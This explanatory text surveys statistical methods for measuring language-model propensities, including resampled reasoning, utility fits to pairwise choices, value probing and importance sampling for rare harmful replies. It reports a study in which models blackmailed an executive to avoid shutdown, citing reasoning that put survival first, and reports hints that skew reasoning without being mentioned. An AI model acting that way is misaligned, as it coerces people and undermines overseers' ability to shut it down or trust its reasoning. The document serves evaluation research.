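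In the earlier example, a chatbot that received half a file falsely claims to have read all of it in 3% of its replies. If the first token is "No", the rate falls to zero. After "I" it rises to 10%, and after "Yes" it rises to 60%. Weighting these rates by the probabilities of the three tokens gives back the original 3%. This is true at every step, since the current rate is always the average of the rates that could follow it:

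r(t) = Σ p(w) × r(t+1 after w), summed over every possible next token w

On average, the rate therefore neither rises nor falls. In this example, it eventually reaches 0% in 97 replies out of 100 and 100% in the other three. If a researcher plots the rate for only the three false replies, the lines will climb from 3% to 100%. Chance draws alone would produce this climb, so it doesn't by itself show that the chatbot gradually decided to deceive.

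In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured these changes in GPT-3.5. They generated one reply to a question. Then, at each token position in the reply, they took up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 endings after each. They repeated this for 30 questions from each of seven tasks, mostly puzzles, mathematics and general knowledge.

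In one case, the model had to identify an American actress by her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, had a probability of about 40% at the start of the reply and was the most likely answer until the 34th token, when the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". Almost every ending after that gave Mia Sara, who was born on the same day of a different year, and the probability of this wrong answer was nearly 100% by the end. A tester who looked only at the model's confidence in its final words would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

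Sharp changes of this kind appeared in 63% of the replies to a puzzle about the last letters of names, but in none of the replies to a simple puzzle about coins. Some occurred at tokens that seem irrelevant. In a word problem about electricity use, for example, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis. Such cases support the view that some rare behaviors are slips, because opening a parenthesis can hardly reflect a preference for one answer.

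Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a person who says "hole" by accident when telling a story about a hotel will correct the word, whereas a language model may continue with a story about a hole. They add that models with hidden reasoning may behave differently. Their experiments used a model from before such reasoning became common, and none of the tasks involved values. The method also takes a lot of computation, about a million tokens for each reply they analyzed.

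### Resampling a model's reasoning

Reasoning models can take different routes to the same answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, describes two replies that reached the same correct answer with working that differed token by token. A reader can therefore learn little from one line of reasoning about which parts of it mattered.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 lines of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They then sampled 100 new continuations from each sentence, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95.

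Deleting a sentence once does not always remove its idea, because the model may make the same point again a few lines later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. They counted the attempts this took, a number they call the sentence's resilience, and measured how much the outcomes changed once the idea was gone.

The reasoning sometimes contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Removing these ideas took only one to four attempts and hardly changed the outcomes, though anyone looking for the model's values would naturally focus on them. The effect was 0.001 to 0.003 on the researchers' scale, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points if the outcome were a simple choice with even odds and the scale uses natural logarithms. Sentences that planned the blackmail were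 harder to remove and had a larger effect.

This is evidence against the view that stating a value causes an action, but it does not show that the model has no concern for its survival. A tendency could influence many sentences without any of them mentioning it. Macar and colleagues say their result is not definitive because their method examines only the text, not the calculations that produced it.

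They also inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical objections. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from another context barely changed the rate of blackmail, because the model often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sampling from the model until it produced a sentence with the right meaning had a larger effect, and in some cases blackmail stopped altogether. An experimenter who inserts a moral argument and sees no change may therefore underestimate how much the model's own moral reasoning affects what it does.

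A second experiment studied influences that a model's written reasoning never mentions. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and found 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of the wrong answer by at least ten percentage points. For each, they chose a line of reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its first few sentences into a prompt without the hint, sampled 100 endings, and repeated this while copying more and more of the sentences.

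The rate of the wrong answer usually rose gradually as Macar and colleagues copied more sentences, with no single sentence responsible. They conclude that the hint biases many small steps, and that the model's reasoning is genuine but skewed. Some rise was inevitable, because they had selected reasoning that ended in the wrong answer. It is more telling that the model without the hint did not notice and correct the errors. Comparing this reasoning with reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without any hint would show how much of the rise is due to the hint.

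The researchers used a similar approach to study hiring, asking a small model, Qwen3-8B, whether to interview applicants whose résumés were identical except for the name and email address. Names suggesting a Black woman and a White man led to different interview rates, although models almost never mention race or gender as a reason. Some reasons for rejection or acceptance appeared more often with one name than with the other. In a statistical analysis, differences in which kinds of sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions, on average.

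This bias can't be seen in a single reply, since each gives ordinary reasons that could apply to any candidate. It shows up only in how often each reason appears over hundreds of replies, so it fits the idea of a propensity well. But the researchers chose Qwen3-8B because its decisions varied, and they analyzed only eight prompts on which it accepted the candidate about half the time. If a model rejected a candidate every time, the acceptance rate would be zero from the first token to the last, and resampling couldn't show which part of the reasoning mattered.

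## Studies that infer preferences from the spread of choices

People also vary when they answer the same question twice, and psychologists have long treated that variation as evidence of how strongly they prefer one option. Someone who picks tea over coffee 84% of the time presumably has a stronger preference for tea than someone who picks it 55% of the time. Random utility models use these percentages to estimate the strength of a preference, and researchers have begun fitting them to the sampled choices of chatbots.

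### From frequencies to utilities

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone published an early model of this kind in 1927. He wanted to place things that have no physical measure, such as the seriousness of crimes, on a numerical scale, using only people's judgments of which of two crimes was worse. He assumed that each item makes an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next around a fixed average, and that people pick whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. Economists call these strengths utilities. If the utilities of A and B vary independently along bell curves with means μ and variances σ², then

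P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If someone chooses option A over option B 84% of the time, Φ(z) is 0.84 and z is about 0.994. When each utility has a variance of 1, the denominator is √2 (about 1.414), so the two mean utilities differ by 0.994 × 1.414, or about 1.41.

The psychologist Duncan Luce reached a similar formula in 1959 from a different assumption, that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what else is on offer. Economists usually write his rule as

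P(A over B) = exp(u_A) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)) = σ(u_A − u_B)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as before. This is the softmax with two options. A language model that must answer with the token "A" or "B" therefore follows the rule automatically, with its token scores as the utilities. In this form, a rate of 84% corresponds to a gap of ln(0.84/0.16), or about 1.66. The figure differs from 1.41 because the two formulas use different units.

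Either formula can convert any single percentage into a utility gap, so the gap for one pair adds no information beyond the percentage. Adding a third option makes the formulas testable. If A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Luce's rule predicts that A will beat C about 92% of the time, and Thurstone's formula with equal variances predicts about 94%. If A actually beats C only 60% of the time, no utilities can fit all three results under either formula. A good fit over many pairs would therefore partly answer Eagle's complaint that "propensity" merely renames the frequencies.

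### Five hundred states of the world

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstone's formula to the choices of 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments, they drew ten replies at temperature 1, then swapped the order of the outcomes and repeated the question, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

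Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to test. The researchers started with a random selection of pairs, fitted the utilities, and then added pairs of outcomes that had close estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

Larger models chose more decisively, and their choices formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets of three options, but the rate fell below 1% in the largest models. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict the utilities from a model's internal activity, and in larger models these programs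 were nearly as accurate as the original fit.

"Utility Engineering" concludes that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". In its best-known example, it calculates that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

That figure needs careful reading. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of N lives,

U(N) = a ln N + b

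and looked for quantities with equal utility. The number of American lives worth one Japanese life is then

N = exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a_US)

The exchange rate depends on the slope a as much as on the gap between the countries. If the slope is 0.2 (an invented value), an exchange rate of ten to one requires a gap of only 0.46. With that gap, Thurstone's formula with variances of 1 predicts that the model chooses one Japanese life over one American life about 63% of the time. With a slope of 1, the same gap gives an exchange rate of about 1.6 to one. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference between countries in a model whose choices depend little on how many lives are at stake.

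### A habit of answering "A"

GPT-4o's choices also depended on the order of the options. Offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed first. In both orders, it took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick something. As evidence, they show that pooling the results of both orders makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

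A simpler explanation fits the same facts. Suppose the model adds a fixed bonus of 3 to the score of the letter "A", and the car scores 0.5 higher than $3,000. The model then picks the car 97% of the time when the car is listed first and 8% of the time when it is listed second. At $10,000 or $1,000, the gap between the options is larger than the bonus. Pooling would improve the fit here too, because it cancels the bonus, whether or not the bonus is related to indifference.

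Pooling also distorts the size of the gap. The two rates average 52%, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.09 instead of 0.5. Averaging the log-odds of the two rates, 3.5 and −2.5, would recover 0.5 exactly.

The pooled 52% is not the behavior rate of either prompt. Part of the spread that Thurstone's formula treats as fluctuating utilities comes from the experimenters' reordering and would remain even if the model answered each prompt the same way every time.

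### An option to stay neutral

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that forcing a choice helped create the ranking of countries. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders, three times each at temperature 1. On a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o valued the countries unequally, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option every time, so all 11 countries received the same score.

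Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so they did not test the ten-to-one figure itself. They conclude that the answers result largely from how researchers ask.

The neutral answer isn't necessarily more accurate, however. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny favoring one country when asked outright, and companies train chatbots to treat people equally. An employer can sincerely report having no preference between two applicants and still tend to call the one with the more familiar name. That tendency matters if software must choose one of two people. In a utility model, a neutral reply would mean that the difference in utility is too small to mention, while a forced choice shows which option has the higher utility. Together, the results suggest that GPT-4o uses nationality as a tie-breaker, a weaker finding than the "deeply ingrained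 biases" that Mazeika and colleagues describe.

Format also affected the results of Khan and colleagues' other experiments. They asked five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also had the models rate job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, individualist or collectivist. Asking for a reason before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

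Mazeika and colleagues had found in their own checks that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different labels for the options, and changes in wording. These results are compatible with those of Khan and colleagues, who changed the scale, because Mazeika and colleagues kept the forced choice between two outcomes in all of their checks. A correlation across outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike can also stay high while many choices between outcomes with similar utilities change.

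### Whether moral choices form a ranking

Utilities can represent choices only if the choices fit a ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tests whether models' moral choices do. The researchers used short descriptions of wrongdoing, each involving a violation of one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two violations was worse, covering all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders. They read 60 sets of 21 probabilities from the next-token distribution at temperature 1 and compared each set with three standards.

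| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| One order, weakly followed | Every pair agrees with a single ranking at least 50% of the time | 36 of 60 |
| One order, firmly followed | Every pair agrees with a single ranking at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of orders | The model could be drawing a complete ranking at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

Six of the eight sets that met the 90% standard came from GPT-5.2.

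The researchers emphasize how often the models failed, but 36 of the 60 sets of preferences fit a single order, which is far better than chance. If each of the 21 preferences in a set pointed in a random direction, only about one set in 416 would fit. The 40% failure rate also conflicts less than it seems to with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, because seven principles make 35 triples and a cycle in any one of them breaks the order. If each triple had a 1% chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others, about 30% of sets would fail.

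The mixture standard matters for the reading on which each sample comes from a different character. A ranking that places x above y and y above z must also place x above z. If a model drew its rankings at random, its choice probabilities would therefore have to satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Suppose the first two probabilities are 90% and the third is 60%. They pass the weak test because all three favor the same order, but they fail the mixture test, which requires the third to be at least 80%. At a temperature of 2, the same model's probabilities would be 75%, 75% and 55%. It would then pass the mixture test, because the third would only need to be at least 50%.

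Temperature can therefore change whether the choices fit a mixture, but not whether they fit a single weak order, because it never reverses which of two tokens is more probable. The 13 passes are evidence against random draws from complete rankings at temperature 1, but weaker evidence about the weights.

The order in which the violations appeared also had a large effect. Reversing it changed the ranking, or whether there was one at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. For example, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

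None of this was visible once each model's probabilities were averaged over severity levels and presentation orders. On these averages, four of the five models met both the weak single-order standard and the mixture standard. Their rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Before averaging, Gemini had not met the mixture standard in any of its 12 separate sets.

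Averaging can create a ranking that appears in none of the sets being averaged. In an invented example, one set has A beating B 90% of the time, B beating C 90% of the time, and C beating A 60% of the time. Another has B beating A 60% of the time, C beating B 60% of the time, and A beating C 90% of the time. Both sets are cycles, but on average A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 65% of the time, which is a consistent ranking.

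Some of the agreement between models may also come from the materials. Human raters had judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts at every level, so the models may have ranked physical care first because those acts were worse, not because of a principle. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning, and they leave open whether it would make the choices more consistent.

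### Which probability to read

The method used to extract an answer's probability from a model affects the result. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, using open models from several families with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The first method reads the probability of the option's label, such as "A". The second uses the perplexity (the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities) of the full answer, such as "A. Strongly agree". The third samples ten replies at temperature 1 and counts how often each answer appears.

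All three gave different results when the researchers changed the prompt style or the order and labels of the options, though perplexity changed least and results varied less in larger models. Token labels can also mislead because some models give most of the probability to "A" with a space before it, which is a separate token. Reading the wrong token can change more than half of the answers.

Perplexity may be stable partly because of how it is calculated. Suppose a model gives label "A" a probability of 90% and "B" 10%, that each full answer has four tokens, and that the other three are nearly certain once the label is given. Averaging over four tokens takes the fourth root of each probability, and after rescaling the split becomes 63% to 37%. This is the same as raising the temperature to 4. Flatter distributions can't shift as far, which may be why perplexity gave smaller shifts than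 the other methods for every model, but fewer changes to the top answer only for some.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the measured values predict anything else. They used GPT-4-turbo to write everyday scenarios with two possible actions, such as taking elderly parents into one's home or finding them a care home nearby. The models rated each action, and the researchers compared these ratings with the models' answers to the related survey question. The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. Rating an action is easier than taking it, so the link to real behavior could be even weaker.

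All three methods measure an output probability, which is how likely the model is to give an answer. This differs from a probability that the model states in its reply. Suppose a chatbot is asked 100 times about the friend who left early and gives honest advice every time. When asked another 100 times how sure it is that honesty is right, it answers "70%" 95 times and "80%" five times. No decoding rule makes the resulting figures agree, because 100% is the behavior rate for honest advice, 95% is the rate of the answer "70%", and 70% is the confidence stated in that answer.

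Asking a model to state probabilities can change its answers. VentureBeat described Verbalized Sampling, a 2025 technique that asks a model for several possible answers with a probability for each. These answers were more varied than the model's usual replies, so the usual replies had shown a narrower range than the model could produce. A tester would have to sample the model's outputs to check whether the stated probabilities match any output probability. For factual claims, a tester can also compare the stated probabilities with how often the claims turn out to be true. A stated weight for honesty can't be checked that way, so a tester can only check whether it predicts the model's choices.

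### Samples that lean toward the ideal

Even a well-measured output probability may reflect both what is typical and what the model represents as ideal. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) propose that a sampled answer starts from the typical and shifts toward the ideal. Psychologists had found a similar pattern in the numbers that first come to people's minds.

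In an earlier version of the work, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), the researchers asked GPT-4 three separate questions about each of 40 topics. One asked for the average, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. Another asked for the ideal, and the last asked for the first number that came to mind. They measured the lean as

lean = (average − sample) × sign(average − ideal) / |average − ideal|

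so that 0 means the sample equals the average and 1 means it equals the ideal. In a run at temperature 0, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.5 hours of television, an ideal of 2 and a first number of 2.5, for a lean of about 0.67. In their main runs, at temperature 0.8, the sample fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of the 36 topics with usable answers. A coin toss would do that well less than 5% of the time.

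These 24 topics are weaker evidence than they appear, because many of the first numbers have little to do with the question. GPT-4's first number for calories in a day averaged 3.7, although it had put the typical intake at 2,400. Most of its other first numbers were also close to 3. The ideal number of lies, parking tickets or cheating students is zero, so a small number often falls on the ideal side of the average by default. A program that answered 3.3 to every question would have scored 26 out of 36.

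Their other experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set both the typical value and the ideal. They invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 imaginary people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. Some prompts called the hobby healthy and gave better grades to people who did more of it, others did the reverse, and a control prompt gave no grades. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in every condition, but the first number it gave shifted toward the hours that earned better grades.

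If the effect is general, a sample is a biased guide to both the typical and the ideal. Someone who asks a chatbot for a typical amount of exercise may get a figure shifted toward what people ought to do, and someone who reads the same figure as the chatbot's ideal will understate that ideal. The 70% rate of honest advice about the friend could likewise reflect both how often people give such advice and how strongly the model's training favored it. Asking about the typical and the ideal separately, as Sivaprasad and colleagues did, can distinguish them. But the ideal can also come from the prompt, as it did in the glubbing experiment, where GPT-4 had no prior view on glubbing. A lean toward an ideal therefore doesn't show whether the ideal is the model's or the prompt's.

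### Bands instead of rankings

In a random utility model, a higher utility always makes a choice more likely. The ideal-band model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, whose basic formula is P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), also allows for too much of a tendency. Without an adjustment, narrow bands would have low peaks, and a system in exactly the right place would still seem to fail often. The researchers therefore make the curve steeper for narrow bands and rescale its peak. If r is half the width of the band,

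a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

where a′ replaces a in the basic formula. For the earlier question about risky bets, with a band from −3 to 1 and a starting slope of 1, r is 2 and a′ is about 1.65. The probability of a good answer is 100% at the center of the band and about 54% at its edges.

The researchers placed each model on the scale by finding the θ that made its answers to about 250 questions most likely. Without any instruction, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk, close to the reckless end. Most models moved in the direction the system prompt specified, although GPT-4o and some others resisted prompts about introversion.

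The researchers then tested whether propensities help predict results on tasks not designed to measure them. They had GPT-4.1 rate how much each question in six existing tests, including questions from the SAT and the LSAT (a law school entrance exam), called on various abilities and propensities. For each of 12 models, a statistical program used these ratings to forecast which questions the model would get right. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right received a higher forecast than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

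When the program forecast an entire test it had not seen, adding propensities to abilities raised the score by an average of 0.019, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. When it had already seen questions from the same tests, the gain was 0.0015, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate trial with 360 questions, half of them unanswerable, the average score rose from about 0.68 to 0.69.

The gains are small, although most exam questions leave little room for a trait like risk aversion to matter. The forecasts also relied on ratings of the questions rather than directly on the positions the researchers had estimated for each model. The results show that propensity ratings carry some information about new tasks, but not that a position measured on one set of questions determines behavior on another.

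### What choice rates leave undetermined

Utilities fitted to choices have no natural unit. In the logistic form, with a decoding temperature T,

P(A over B) = σ((u_A − u_B) / T)

so the rate determines only the gap divided by the temperature. Thurstone's formula has the same ambiguity, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gap of 1.41 in the first example held only because we set the variances to 1.

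Knowing the decoding temperature does not fully solve the problem, since training can sharpen or flatten a model's scores without changing what it favors. If one chatbot recommends honesty 84% of the time and another 70%, the first may have a stronger preference or only a sharper distribution. The same doubt applies to the finding that larger models choose more decisively. Mazeika and colleagues reported that average utilities at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. But a correlation stays the same when every utility doubles, so this result shows that the utilities' relative positions were stable but does not measure their strength.

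The ratio of two utility gaps within the same language model doesn't depend on the unit of utility, and neither does an exchange rate between lives, because changing the unit multiplies gaps and slopes by the same number. If the utility model fits, it is therefore meaningful to say that a language model prefers A to B twice as strongly as it prefers C to D. Further evidence is needed to say that one language model prefers A to B twice as strongly as another does.

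If a model picks A every time, the formula gives an infinite gap, and a tester learns only that the gap is large. Even that conclusion depends on the number of samples. Ten A's in ten replies are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any rate of choosing A above 74%, and so with any logistic gap above about 1.05. Similarly, if someone always chooses a free meal over a slap and over a mild insult, we can't tell from those choices whether they consider the slap or the insult worse.

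One solution is to compare the two options through intermediate ones. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D 84% of the time each, the three utility gaps add up to about 4.97. The logistic formula then predicts that A would beat D 99.3% of the time, so A would usually win all ten of ten direct comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues use this approach when they favor comparisons between outcomes with similar utilities, but the sum is only as reliable as the assumption that all the comparisons share a single scale.

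The other solution is to vary the price until the choice changes. GPT-4o took $10,000 over the car every time and the car over $1,000 every time. Neither result shows how much it values the car, but its choice changed somewhere between the two prices. A tester could likewise raise the amount the friend stands to lose from honesty, then compare the loss at which the advice changes with the loss at which the chatbot gives up some other value.

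## Estimating the probability of rare behaviors

If ten sampled replies all favor one option, the probability of the other could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Likewise, a test that finds no cases of a tail behavior, one so rare that a handful of samples will usually miss it, only puts an upper bound on its rate.

### What a clean test rules out

If a behavior has a rate of p, the chance that n independent samples from the same context all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

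(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound, since any higher rate would produce a clean run of that length less than 5% of the time. The bound after a hundred clean samples is therefore almost 3%, which is how often the chatbot in the earlier example falsely claimed to have read a whole file. Ten thousand clean samples lower the bound to 0.03%, and about three million lower it to one in a million.

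Rates that low matter because people use chatbots so much. If a behavior has a rate of one in a million and the chatbot gives a million replies, we should expect one occurrence on average. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

If a behavior has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each response, a million independent samples will miss it about 37% of the time and show it twice or more about 26% of the time. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, the behavior would occur about 2,500 times a day.

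Estimating a rate takes more samples than putting an upper bound on it, because the tester has to see the behavior several times. An estimate based on ten occurrences has a standard error of about a third of its value. For a rate of one in 100,000, collecting ten occurrences takes about a million replies, and the tester learns little from nearly all of them.

### Rare replies and rare prompts

If a chatbot gives dishonest replies 1% of the time, averaged over many prompts, every prompt might produce a dishonest reply 1% of the time, or 1% of the prompts might produce one every time. The behavior is rare over samples in the first case and rare over prompts in the second. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) sort earlier research on rare behaviors in much the same way in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

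A model that gives dishonest replies 1% of the time might have a 1% chance of doing so on every prompt, or it might do so every time on 1% of prompts. A test that sends each of 1,000 prompts once will find about ten dishonest replies in either case. Sending each prompt ten times distinguishes the two cases. About 100 replies will be dishonest in both, but they will be spread across about 96 prompts in the first case and come from only about ten prompts in the second.

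Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk for a set of prompts, shown in the first three rows of this table. The figures are for 100 randomly chosen prompts.

| Measure | Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Highest behavior rate among the 100 prompts | 1% | 100% if the set includes a failing prompt (a 63% chance), otherwise 0% |
| Expected share of prompts with a rate above 50% | 0% | 1% |
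| Chance of at least one failure, sending each prompt once | 63% | 63% |
| Chance of at least one failure, sending one of the prompts 100 times | 63% | 1% |

If failures are rare over samples, a user who keeps regenerating the reply will probably get one eventually. If they are rare over prompts, regenerating will almost never produce one, but a user who finds one of the failing prompts can reproduce the failure reliably.

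The two cases also support different value attributions. When every prompt fails 1% of the time, the chatbot has a strong and uniform tendency toward honesty, and the exceptions come from the random draw. They may disappear under greedy decoding, so the 1% belongs to the weights and the decoding rule together. When 1% of prompts always fail, the draw plays no part. The chatbot has a sure-fire disposition in each context, and the honest description of it includes an exception. If all the failing prompts involve criticism of the user's employer, for example, the chatbot seems to rank something above honesty in that situation, and a researcher can test this by writing more prompts of the same kind. (Whether either sort of failure disproves the claim that it values honesty is a separate question.)

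### Ten thousand replies to each request

Real models fall between these extremes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) showed this for refusals. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests from a standard collection, without jailbreaks, to five open models trained to refuse such requests. They collected one greedy reply to each request, then 10,000 replies at temperature 1. A second language model scored the replies for harm from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

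| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B therefore has a small but nonzero probability of complying with most requests that it refuses under greedy decoding. The number of samples even affected which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B in small samples, but to more requests with over 1,000 replies per request.

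Like Larsen's flip rates, the last column depends on the number of samples and doesn't show how often the models comply. A request with a true rate of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being included.

The column is also very sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge mistook one harmless reply in 10,000 for a harmful one, 63% of requests would appear in the column even for a model that never complied. Olmo's 17.9% limits this worry a little, because it means the judge mislabeled at most about two in 100,000 of Olmo's replies this way, assuming the errors were spread evenly over the requests. The judge may have made this mistake more often with the other models, whose replies differ from Olmo's. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make errors and could miss harmful replies from a capable system.

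### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, and Angell and colleagues' main contribution is a cheaper method. Importance sampling, an old technique in statistics, draws replies from a second model that shows the behavior more often and then corrects for the difference. If p is the probability that the original model gives to a reply, q is the probability that the comparison model gives to it, and h is 1 when the judge counts the reply and 0 otherwise, then

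estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ [p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] × h(yᵢ)

where y₁ to yₖ are k replies drawn from the comparison model in context x. The ratio p/q is the reply's weight. A reply that the comparison model produces 2,000 times as often as the original counts for only 1/2,000.

In the simplest case, a harmful reply has a probability of one in 10,000 in the original model and one in five in the comparison model, so its weight is 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. About 100 of 500 replies from the comparison model will be harmful, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, the correct probability for the original model. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. A tester would need about 1.25 million replies from that model to match the precision of the weighted estimate.

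Actual replies take many forms with many different weights, so the reduction in samples is smaller. Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also tried the method on two behaviors more closely related to honesty, flattering the user and inventing facts, with 20 leading questions for each. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest where the behavior was rarest.

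Importance sampling gives the right answer on average as long as the comparison model can produce every reply the original can. But a single estimate can still be badly wrong if the comparison model rarely produces some forms of the behavior, a problem Yang and colleagues call under-coverage. For example, a comparison model meant to produce dishonest replies might often make false claims but rarely leave out something important.

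| Form of dishonesty | Original model | Comparison model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| Omission | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 9 |

The true rate is 0.001. In 95% of tests with 500 samples, no omission will appear and the estimate will be about 0.0001, ten times too low. In most of the remaining tests, one omission will appear and add 9/500 to the estimate, making it about 18 times too high. The errors average out over many tests, but a researcher who runs only one will usually see about 100 false claims and a stable estimate, with no sign that it is too low.

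This makes very small estimates hard to trust. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply about five times in a trillion. Direct sampling can't confirm that, since 10,000 harmless replies show only that the rate is below about three in 10,000. They note that their direct estimates are also imprecise at low rates. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 are compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

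Yang and colleagues tested their own version of importance sampling on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting the computation needed to prepare the comparison model. On the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That error is large for most purposes, but such an estimate is still useful to someone who would otherwise know only that the rate is low. However, the two models have only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and simple events with known probabilities are much easier to define than dishonesty. Yang and colleagues also note that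 Angell and colleagues' method needs initial examples of the behavior, which may be hard to get when the behavior is very rare.

### Copying the promising replies

Liu and colleagues draw every token from the original model instead of using the comparison model. Their method, Weighted Ensemble, generates many replies in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. It then copies replies in small groups and discards some from large ones until the groups are about the same size, adjusting the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

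In the earlier example about the file, about 810 of 900 unfinished replies would begin with "No", 54 with "I" and 36 with "Yes". The method would instead continue 300 from each group.

| First token | Group's total weight | Weight of each reply | False claims among 300 replies | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 0.06 | 0.0002 | 30 | 0.006 |
| Yes | 0.04 | 0.00013 | 180 | 0.024 |

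The contributions add up to the correct 3%, but the tester now has 210 false claims to work with, compared with about 27 from plain sampling.

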